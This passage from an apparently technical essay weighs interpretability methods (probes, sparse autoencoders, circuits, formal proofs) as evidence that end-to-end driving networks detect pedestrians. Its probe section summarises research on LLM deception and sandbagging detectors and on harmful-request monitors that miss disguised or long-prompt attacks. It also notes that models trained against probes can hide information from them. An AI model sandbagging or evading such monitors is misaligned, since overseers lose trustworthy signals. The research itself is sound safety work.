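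| Property removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Word prediction before | After | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

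BERT's predictions depended heavily on parts of speech and not at all on where phrases start, although probes could read both. The random deletions account for about half of the drop in the first row. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the deleted part-of-speech tags back as an extra input and retrained its final stage, its accuracy returned to 92.7%, which suggests the procedure had removed little else of importance.

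The last row covers only one point in the network. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last. When the words to be predicted were hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. In a driving model, an average like this could hide the cases that matter. Deleting a pedestrian signal could leave the average plan unchanged even if the signal determines whether the car brakes in one frame out of a thousand. The team would therefore have to delete the signal in frames where a pedestrian ought to change the plan.

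### Confounded labels and new data

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, so a pedestrian probe can end up detecting crossings. In recent work on language models, the clearest examples of this problem are probes for deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one in 2025, a logistic regression on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced its results. The probe was meant to detect the intention to lie, but *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive and may be distinguishing creative from factual writing.

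In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) measured how well deception probes transfer. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios from the same 2025 work, using a smaller Llama model, and tested it on three other deception datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Random guessing would give 0.5, and probes trained directly on each dataset reached 0.87 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information, but the direction the first probe learned from role-play did not fully capture it.

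Yoo and Skapars partly fixed this. They split the role-play activations into 100 main directions of variation and had a language model describe each one from examples, without seeing the other datasets. They then trained a probe on the 19 directions that seemed most likely to generalise. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. They didn't test whether the model used any of these directions.

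Probes for harmful requests show even larger drops in accuracy. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), the probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that some of these failures have a specific, fixable cause. Its simplest linear probe averages its score over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a prompt. That probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, where a few harmful lines barely change the average. The probe the team selected takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks, although its training data included none. A probe on a driving network could fail the same way, since a distant child affects only a few cells of a bird's-eye-view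 grid, and the same fix might work.

Looking for the highest score can also produce too many false alarms. One variant caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to disguise them. Although the cause of these errors also applies to driving, I would be wary of assuming the same error rates there, because pedestrians aren't disguised to evade detection and "is there a person ahead?" is a far more definite property than "is this deceptive?".

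Training a model against a probe can make the probe uninformative, because the model may learn to keep the information where the probe doesn't read it.

### Testing a probe by changing the activations

To test directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can push the activations along the corresponding direction and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) did this with models that forecast the movements of road users from their past positions and a map. Linear probes could read a road user's speed class, acceleration, direction and type. On the Waymo data, the speed probe was 94.5% accurate.

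They then computed a control vector **v** for each property, which is the main direction in which activations differ between opposite cases, such as slow and fast. Adding a multiple of it, **h**′ = **h** + τ**v**, changed the forecasts systematically. Over a range of plus or minus 50% in forecast speed, the correlation between τ and the change in speed was 0.988. On Argoverse 2, where the speed probe was only 75.3% accurate, the correlation fell to 0.877. Results from two datasets are weak evidence that probe accuracy predicts how well the vector controls the forecasts, but they show that the forecasts depend on something along this direction.

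It is less clear what the probes detect. The control vector from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was only 10.9 degrees from the one from "slow" to "fast". Taş and Wagner had expected the two to be similar, since vehicles are usually faster. The similarity is a serious problem for a safety claim, because intervening on "pedestrian" would be almost the same as intervening on "slow". This problem was not apparent from the accuracy of the road-user type probe, which was the highest of the four. A probe's weights can differ from the control vector, so the probe may have separated the two properties better. A team could check this by testing the probe on slow-moving cars and running children, which don't fit the usual association between type and speed.

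Jeon and colleagues altered driving models' predictions about a neighbouring vehicle and used a second probe to read the resulting plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for a forecasting model. Most of these cases tested whether the plan would adapt to an invented conflict, and only 34 of the 181 replaced a wrong prediction with a correct one. The counts alone don't show how often a random change of equal size would have altered the plan, a comparison that was important for BERT.

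The study also measured how late a dangerous vehicle appeared in the models' internal state. In the imitation model, the signal for the other vehicle became concentrated near the car only in the last ten time steps, one second before impact. A frame-by-frame score would count a probe that fired then as correct, but at 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres in that second, which is too short a distance to stop in.

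Another reply to the critics is to combine several probes. Averaging makes the result depend less on the luck of a single fit, which matters because DeepMind trained each of its designs from 100 random starting points and found that the results varied substantially. But probes that read the same activations can all fail together. If glare has removed the information about a pedestrian before the chosen layer, no combination of probes on that layer will recover it.

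A second check with its own input offers more protection. DeepMind's probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a separate language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the pair made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty intervals were wide. In a car, the second check could be an ordinary detector that works from the images. It would check only the cases in which the probe was unsure, so it would miss the probe's confident mistakes.

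### Failure detectors for robots

A probe can also estimate the risk of failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to detect failures in robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The network takes the last layer's activations and outputs a score that rises as an attempt goes wrong. It is trained on recorded attempts at a range of tasks, each labeled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when the trouble began. Reading the activations adds less than a millisecond per step.

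They left some tasks out of training, including three of the ten in one simulated benchmark. The two versions of the detector had average AUROCs of about 0.81 and 0.82 on new attempts at tasks seen in training, and 0.77 and 0.78 on the tasks left out. The detector's signal is useful but far less accurate than the pedestrian budget requires.

Of the alarms that used no activations and needed no extra computation, the best compared each planned movement with the previous plan for the same moment. It averaged 0.74 on unfamiliar tasks across the three simulated settings where both methods applied, against about 0.79 for *SAFE*. The activations helped, but most of the signal was available without them. In one real-robot example, the alarm came after the object had slipped from the gripper. A robot can pick the object up again, but a driving alarm is useless if it comes after the equivalent mistake.

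Training such a detector requires examples of failure, and a good driving model produces few. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this shortage in language models. With one to ten examples of spam, adding 1,750 examples of ordinary email raised the AUROC by 0.045 on average, compared with using equal numbers of each. With 50 or more examples of spam, the extra email made no difference. Artificial examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but larger quantities made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn that model's writing style. A driving probe trained on simulated collisions could similarly learn to detect features of the simulator.

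Half the examples in their test sets were spam, but far fewer than half of the frames in ordinary driving lead up to a failure. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 does, and the detector catches every one but also raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. It would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one. At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every ten seconds.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

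*SAFE* sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that turns a detector's raw scores into a guaranteed rate of false alarms. The detector can be good or bad, and its scores needn't be probabilities. A simple version uses each attempt's highest score, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains. (*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes over the course of an attempt.)

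Suppose a team has 99 successful drives and will accept false alarms on 5% of such drives. It records the highest failure score in each drive, sorts the 99 scores from low to high and uses the 95th as the threshold. If another successful drive is exchangeable with these, meaning that every order of the 100 drives is equally likely, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

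This guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would also satisfy it, and would miss about 95% of failed drives. The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the drives take place in rain, a detector could raise false alarms on 32% of those and 2% of the others and still meet the guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when conditions change. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states its version only for new runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), such guarantees don't strictly hold in use because the environment changes, hardware wears and sensors drift.

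*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a theorem on how much a shift can cost. With *N* calibration examples, an allowed error rate of ε can grow to

ε + N/(N + 1) · (2d − d²)

where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. With many examples and *d* = 0.05, an allowance of 5% grows to almost 15%. For an allowance of 1 in 10,000, the same shift would leave a bound of nearly 10%, which is worthless for the pedestrian claim. And the team can't calculate *d* for a city where it hasn't yet driven.

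To limit misses instead of false alarms, the team can calibrate on encounters with pedestrians. It records the probe's highest score in each encounter while the car can still stop, and sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores. With 9,999 encounters, the chance of missing the next pedestrian is at most 1 in 10,000, provided the encounters are exchangeable. That chance is an average over the sets of encounters the team might have collected. For any one set, there is a 37% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 1 in 10,000, which is too much uncertainty for a safety case.

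### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the team has fixed its threshold and wants to show with 95% confidence that the probe misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. Kalra and Paddock's formula for failure-free miles works equally well for independent encounters:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The test requires about 30,000 encounters without a miss, which matches the 3/*n* rule. If the probe misses once, the requirement rises to about 47,000 encounters, and if it misses twice, to about 63,000. A probe that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. Even a probe with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss.

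Labelling that many encounters is harder than collecting them. A hundred cars that each pass ten pedestrians an hour would collect them in 30 hours, but the labels have to be more reliable than the probe. If annotators mark a pedestrian who isn't there in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the test will show about 30 false misses, and someone has to examine each one.

The calculation also depends on the encounters being independent, but frames are not independent, because a network that overlooks a man in one frame will probably overlook him in the next. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames is 50 minutes of video, which contains 600 encounters if each lasts five seconds. Six hundred encounters without a miss support a miss rate below about 1 in 200, which is fifty times weaker than the claim.

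Separate encounters can also be correlated. Twenty pedestrians on the same evening drive share the same rain, streetlights and dirty lens. A standard correction from survey sampling multiplies the required number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of encounters per drive and ρ is the correlation between two encounters on the same drive. With 20 encounters per drive and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the team needs about 87,000 encounters. The correction is rough for events this rare, and estimating ρ would require some misses to study.

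A total of 30,000 encounters can also include too few from the conditions where the risk is greatest. If only 300 of them happened at night in the rain and the probe missed none of those, the test supports only the claim that the miss rate in those conditions is below 1%, a bound a hundred times the limit.

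## Sparse features and circuits in driving models

If a network has learned to brake less near bus stops, a pedestrian probe won't reveal it, and few teams would think to train a probe for bus stops. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might reveal it, because nobody has to choose its features in advance. If SAEs worked well enough, their features could serve in place of the modular car's list of components. Two 2026 studies tried SAEs on end-to-end driving models, and two more tried them on robot arms, where closed-loop tests are easier to run.

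### Training the autoencoder

Gagvani and colleagues built a small driving model for their study. It takes one front-camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds and a route command (straight, left or right). The motion and the command form a query, a list of 384 numbers, which passes through four processing blocks that each add information from the image. The model generates 50 candidate trajectories from the final query, and a scoring stage picks one. Image information can reach the trajectory only through the query, so the query is a sensible place to look for features.

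They recorded the query for 415,663 training frames and trained an SAE to rebuild it from a few parts:

1. Subtract a typical query, centre the result and scale it to length 1. Call this **x**.
2. Multiply **x** by a learned matrix to get a score for each of 384 features. Keep the 24 highest scores and set the rest, and any negative ones, to zero: **z** = ReLU(TopK(W_enc **x**, 24)).
3. Rebuild the query as **x̂** = W_dec **z**. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so **x̂** is a weighted sum of at most 24 directions.
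4. Adjust both matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖**x** − **x̂**‖², plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating.

The loss has no term for pedestrians or any other concept. The hope is that the network describes each scene with a few of many possible properties, so that the best way to rebuild a query from 24 directions is to give each property its own direction.

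SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Here both are 384, so if the planner tracks more than 384 properties, some must share a feature or be left out. However, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) warn in *Driving the Wrong Way* that larger SAEs trained on a limited number of driving scenes are more likely to memorise those scenes.

### Putting names to features

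Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, labelled features in models that control robot arms, using the recordings that activated each feature most. They looked for features whose activation rose and fell with a recognisable event, such as a grasp, then checked whether the same event activated the feature in other recordings. They could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features.

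That 79% is less reassuring than it looks, because a feature that activates only for one particular scene also counts as interpretable. In a driving model, for example, a "pedestrian" feature might activate only at one busy crossing in Boston. Swann and colleagues trained a classifier to separate such memorised features from general ones, and it classed between 89% and 99.6% of features as memorised, depending on the model and its training data. These shares are rough, because the classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled examples. The more varied dataset produced more general features.

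Besides looking at top-activating frames, Motzkus and Bernhard trace a feature's influence back to the camera image as a heatmap and remove inputs to see which features change. In one driving model they found several features for a car ahead, which differed in sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. They caution that heatmaps can mislead, since a feature for weather or lighting has no particular place in the image. They also consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning.

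### Route, image and braking

Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tend to activate in the same frames and labelled the four resulting groups as slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. When they assigned each frame to its most active group, the group matched the route command in 98.3% of frames.

However, the route command is one of the model's inputs and enters the query directly, so the test mostly shows that the SAE preserved it. The car's speed, which separates the two straight groups, is also an input. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that between 78% and 89% of the frames were straight driving. Always answering "straight" would have been correct for that share of frames.

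To measure how much the features depend on the camera, they ran 9,000 images through the model with every combination of the three route commands and two motions (stationary, and moving at about 6 metres per second), then partitioned the variance in the feature activations.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Route command, motion and their combination | 67.0% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
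| Image in combination with command or motion | 18.5% |

So the image plays some part in about a third of the variance. The shares depend on the experiment's design, which gave turns two-thirds of the weight. In ordinary driving the command varies less, so the image would probably account for more. But the image's share also includes shadows, buildings and everything else in view, so it doesn't measure how much the features depend on road users.

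A further experiment bears more directly on the pedestrian claim. Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing model to turn green lights red in 193 scenes, add pedestrians to 145, and add stop signs to 46, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they amplified the most responsive features one at a time and measured the change in planned braking. If a feature stands for "red light" and the planner uses it, turning a light red should activate the feature, and amplifying the feature should make the car brake.

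A feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was r = 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment positive but moderate, though "weak" would be fairer. Poor edits may partly explain the weak alignment. In one scene the editor deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign, and in another it put the pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path.

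Some single features reliably controlled the driving plan. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where Gagvani and colleagues tested it, by 0.7 standard deviations on average. It was the best braking feature among the 340 that ever activated. But it's unclear what the feature represents. It belongs to the group for fast straight driving, so a reviewer who relied on the group's label wouldn't expect it to make the car brake.

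They also corrected the model's scoring stage by adding a network that estimates the error in each candidate's score from the SAE features. This reduced the average distance from the human path by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. With raw activations in place of SAE features, the same network reduced it by 2.74%, which is 80% of the gain. With an encoder of the same size as the SAE's, trained from scratch for the task, the reduction was 2.86%. The SAE itself therefore contributed about 1 cm.

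All these tests were open-loop. None of them shows whether a car with an amplified braking feature would stop in time.

### Patching and circuits

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two published driving models, GTRS and iPad, on the NAVSIM benchmark. Both models score candidate trajectories and pick the best. GTRS has a separate output head for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. The researchers placed an SAE with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time, just before these heads and measured which features influence which head.

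The direct way to measure this is activation patching. For each frame, replace feature *i* with its average value z̄ᵢ, recompute the output *f* of the head, and average the size of the change:

influence of *i* = average of | f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to z̄ᵢ) |

Each feature needs its own set of reruns, so Motzkus and Bernhard first narrow the field with attribution patching, an estimate based on the gradient:

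estimated effect of *i* = (∂f / ∂zᵢ) · (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

In an invented example, a feature has the value 3 in one frame and averages 1, and the head's output rises by 0.2 for each unit of the feature. The estimated effect is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. One backward pass through the heads gives the estimates for every feature. Each estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between 1 and 3, so it can miss a feature that matters only below some threshold. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore rerun the model for the features with the largest estimates. For each head, they then keep the links whose influence exceeds a set fraction of the strongest link's influence. The links they keep form the circuit.

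This circuit covers only the last step, from features to scores. How the network computed the features from the images is a separate question.

The features for a car ahead influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model has learned that a close car ahead often coincides with a junction or a red light. Relying on this correlation could be dangerous when the car is first in line at a red light, but they don't report testing that case. GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, so the shortcut caused little measurable harm on this benchmark.

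In iPad, removing the rear camera changed no feature, and the prediction had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera. This is useful to know because the car may need the rear view to change lanes. An engineer could also have found this without an SAE, by blanking the rear image and comparing the plans.

### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to repair the model. Their circuit analysis had found that feature 177 had a harmful effect on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every frame and scored the resulting plans.

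| NAVSIM score (higher is better) | With SAE | With SAE, three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The repaired version also beat the original model without an SAE, which scored 0.524 overall. The repair changed only three of 256 numbers and required no retraining, which is impressive if the result holds up.

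The edit may not have removed a specific fault. The edited model makes less progress, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road. Penalising long trajectories might have a similar effect, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't report that comparison. They also don't say what the three features represent, or whether they chose them using different scenes from those used for the final score.

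Their comparison of SAEs raises another doubt about the repair's gain. Eight of the SAEs they trained on GTRS explained more than 98% of the variance in its activations. With these in place and no feature suppressed, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, a wider spread than the 0.096 gained by the repair. The benchmark score is evidently very sensitive to small disturbances just before the scoring heads. Zeroing random sets of three features would show how often such a disturbance raises the score by chance.

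### Closed-loop tests on robot arms

In robot studies, researchers can intervene on the model, run it, and observe what the arm does. Swann and colleagues amplified a feature that normally activates when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. In three simulated tasks, the arm moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Amplifying a feature for carrying objects made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In both cases the behaviour fitted a label they had assigned beforehand, which is better evidence for a label than anything in the driving studies. They also report that many features with equally clean labels had limited or unpredictable effects.

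In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran controls that the driving studies lack. They worked with two robot models, OpenVLA and π0.5, and picked features that activate around events such as a grasp or a release. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, zeroing a single top-ranked feature usually reduced the success rate from 96% to nearly zero. Zeroing random features caused average losses of only 1 to 23 percentage points, so the method does find features that affect performance.

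It was worse at finding features that matter for a particular event. When Jin and colleagues partly suppressed features chosen for an event in one task, success fell by 24 points on that task and by 27 points on a different one. They conclude that many of these features are involved in movements common to several tasks.

They also compared the SAE with ways of finding a direction to edit that take less compute. The success rate was 99% without any edit and 77% after they partly suppressed an SAE feature. Equally large edits reduced it to 79.5% along a principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary most, and to 89% along a random direction. The SAE edit therefore had only a slightly larger effect than the principal component edit. In OpenVLA, none of these edits made a clear difference.

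### What reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and even a small error can have a large effect on behavior. Jin and colleagues' SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in one layer of OpenVLA, but the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero when they ran it on the reconstructed activations. OpenVLA picks each movement from a list of discrete steps, so a small error can make it pick the wrong step, and the errors build up as the robot moves. In π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, success stayed at 95% or higher for every layer they tested.

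Explained variance is also an average, so it hides rare signals. If a pedestrian signal is present in 1 frame in 1,000 and makes up 10% of the variance in those frames, it makes up about 0.01% of the total variance. An SAE could drop it completely and still explain 99.99%.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found this bias towards common signals in artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The TopK type, which both driving studies use, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the method can work, but pedestrians in the road are rare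 in driving data.

### Different runs, different features

The features an SAE learns can depend on its random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a language model, changing only the starting point, and found that different runs shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more than an older type. Paulo and Belrose advise treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the complete list of features the model uses.

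*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on a smaller language model and found that, on average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. Removing unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs were dividing the same information in different ways. An SAE built from the stable features of several runs was more reproducible and explained only slightly less variance.

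That reply works well for average behaviour but less well for rare hazards, because the unstable features activated less than half as often as the stable ones.

The robot studies conflict less than they seem to. Swann and colleagues recovered similar top features for one recording across several runs. Jin and colleagues found that at most two of the top five features matched between runs, yet zeroing each run's own top features always disrupted the robot. A safety team could therefore freeze one SAE and test claims about its features, but couldn't treat those features as the definitive list of the model's components.

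### Random baselines and plain probes

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual tests distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. They trained SAEs on language models while holding the feature directions at or near random values, or fixing at random which inputs activate each feature. The best of these scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), concept detection (0.69 vs. 0.72) and targeted edits (0.73 vs. 0.72). Features that look meaningful and have effects when edited are therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

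The result may not carry over to driving, because those SAEs had at least 73,728 features, and a chance match is much more likely among that many than among 256 or 384. But neither driving study reports such a baseline for its labels, though it would be easy to run for the route groups. Random directions might well sort the frames by route too, because the command and the car's motion account for so much of the variance.

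However, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used a benchmark based on a large user study and found that SAEs made individual units much more likely to respond to a single concept. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in several kinds of vision model, including features that can be used to steer an image generator's output.

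If a team already knows which property it wants to read, a plain probe on the raw activations is usually a better tool than an SAE, which discards information that a probe can't recover. Jin and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a robot's attempt would succeed. On four sets of tasks, probes on the raw activations had a balanced accuracy of 89–98%, compared with 79–93% for probes on SAE features.

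### Finding, repairing and ruling out defects

The evidence best supports using SAEs to find defects. The suspected link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score is a good example, because few engineers would have thought to test for it. As with the zebra crossings, they could check it against the model's driving behaviour, by erasing the car ahead from scenes with a red light and seeing whether the model still plans to stop.

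The case for repair is weaker. Motzkus and Bernhard improved a benchmark score but reduced progress, and they did not run the controls needed to link the gain to a particular fault. A permanent edit also makes the SAE part of the car's software, so the team would have to validate the whole modified model and check for any driving ability lost in the SAE's reconstruction. Retraining on scenes that expose the defect keeps the SAE out of the car, but the behaviour tests then have to start again.

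The studies don't support the claim that no such defect remains. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their SAE's 384 features out of the grouping because they activated in fewer than 0.5% of frames, too rarely for reliable correlations. Only 161 features ended up in a labelled group. A feature that suppresses braking in an unusual situation would most likely be among the rest, if the SAE captured it at all.

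Testing every feature one at a time wouldn't close the gap either. In the part of π0.5 that processes images and instructions, Jin and colleagues found that zeroing single features lowered success by at most about 5 percentage points. When they dropped 16 active features at random from its first layer, success on one set of tasks fell from 98% to 8%. Features that have little effect when removed alone can therefore matter a great deal together, and even an SAE with 256 features has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples to test.

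## Internal findings as premises in formal proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every combination of a network's features, which testing can't. Verification tools take bounds on the inputs to a network, or to part of one, and calculate which outputs are possible. They can't start from "there is a pedestrian at the kerb", because nobody can write that as a condition on pixels. A team might instead start from "a pedestrian probe fires".

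### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers often prove a large system safe one part at a time. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces one such method, assume-guarantee reasoning, to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component has an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output that holds if the assumption does. If the first half of a network always produces an output with property A, and the second half is safe whenever its input has property A, the whole network is safe.

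In a modular car, the intermediate claim A could be "the perception module's list contains every pedestrian, located to within 50 cm". Engineers can split an end-to-end network at any layer, but the first part passes only a few hundred unlabelled numbers to the second. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool of the same name that offers one way to find a usable A. The tool looks for a pattern of activations at a middle layer that guarantees a given output, and a solver then tries to prove that the inputs of interest always produce that pattern. This makes each proof smaller, but someone still has to define the inputs of interest, which was the original difficulty with camera images.

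### The Audi waypoint network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used a learned reader of activations to define the inputs. They studied an Audi network that turns camera images into the next waypoint and orientation for a car, as a standby for a conventional system. Their method has four steps:

1. Label the training images for a property, such as "the road bends right", and train a small classifier to read it from a layer near the output. The classifier, which they call an input property characterizer, must be correct on every training image.
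2. Record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer over the training set.
3. Have a solver search for any combination of values within those ranges that makes the characterizer fire while the network gives a dangerous output. If none exists, the property is proved for those ranges.
4. In the car, check that the activations stay within the ranges, and raise a warning if they don't.

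An invented layer with two neurons, *a* and *b*, shows how the proof works. The network steers by s = a − b, where negative values mean left and anything below −0.5 is far left. The characterizer fires when a − 0.5b ≥ 0.4, and in training both neurons stayed between 0 and 1. Whenever the characterizer fires, a ≥ 0.4 + 0.5b, so

s = a − b ≥ 0.4 − 0.5b ≥ −0.1

The network therefore can't steer far left on a road that the characterizer classifies as bending right. It might still steer almost straight, since s can be as low as −0.1. The proof depends on the neurons' ranges, because if both neurons could reach 3, s could fall to −1.1 (with a = 1.9 and b = 3).

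The results for the real network were similar. On data from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause.

Recording a separate range for each neuron can also make a proof fail unnecessarily. The worst case in the invented example is a = 0.9 and b = 1, values that may never occur together on the road. Cheng and colleagues excluded some of these combinations by also recording the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons' values.

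A proof of this kind can connect the characterizer to the steering output for every activation value in the ranges, because both depend on the same activations. An ordinary probe can't do this, and an intervention connects them only in the frames that researchers try.

The method works only for properties that are still readable near the output. The characterizer did little better than chance on vehicles in adjacent lanes. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network tends to discard information its output doesn't need. An earlier layer might still contain information about those vehicles, but using that layer would require the solver to handle more of the network.

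Scale is also a problem when networks are updated. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reused ranges from an earlier proof after engineers fine-tuned a waypoint network, and the properties still held in all four tuned versions. The proofs covered only the layers after the convolutions because the tools couldn't handle the convolutional layers, which do most of the image processing.

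### When the characterizer is wrong

The proof treats "the characterizer fires" and "the road bends right" as the same thing. Cheng and colleagues also consider a characterizer that makes mistakes. If γ is the probability that a frame shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer stays silent, the proof says nothing about those frames, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. (They add the condition that the network's output is safe on any training images the characterizer misses.)

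This figure can be misleading for rare hazards, because γ is a share of all frames. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 shows a pedestrian near the car's path. A characterizer that never fires has γ = 0.001, so the guarantee would be 99.9%, although the proof covers no pedestrians. A safety case needs the miss rate among frames or encounters with pedestrians, which the team has to measure as it would for any other probe.

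### Concepts as interfaces

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020), from the car-parts supplier Continental, gives internal findings an explicit place in a safety case. Its template includes the goal that a network uses the correct concepts and relations. For instance, a network that classifies speed-limit signs should be able to tell digits apart. The paper proposes concept enforcement and modularization to support this goal.

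In concept enforcement, engineers choose concepts that matter for the task, train readers for them, and write rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". A solver checks the rules, and if one fails, engineers retrain the network on the counterexamples. In modularization, engineers find concepts that the network has already learned, prune weak connections, and split the network where the concepts are readable. Each piece then has an interface and can be assessed separately. If the split network still drove as well as the original, this would restore much of the safety argument that a modular car allows.

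Schwalbe and Schels tested only the first requirement, that the concepts are readable. Using a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy, they trained readers to locate the digit 3. The best reader's output overlapped the digit's true area by 47%, measured as shared area divided by combined area. That is too imprecise to be a strong basis for a proof, even though the digit is printed on a standard sign. Pedestrians vary far more in appearance, so they would probably be harder to locate.

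Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, moved on to people. They attached readers for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, and checked the rule that body parts belong to a person. Because the readings are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, they used fuzzy logic, which gives a rule a degree of truth. One version scores "if *a* then *b*" as

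1 − a + a·b

If the reader is 0.9 confident of an arm at some pixel and the detector is 0.1 confident of a person there, the rule's score is 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19. A low score suggests that the detector has missed someone whose arm the network registered.

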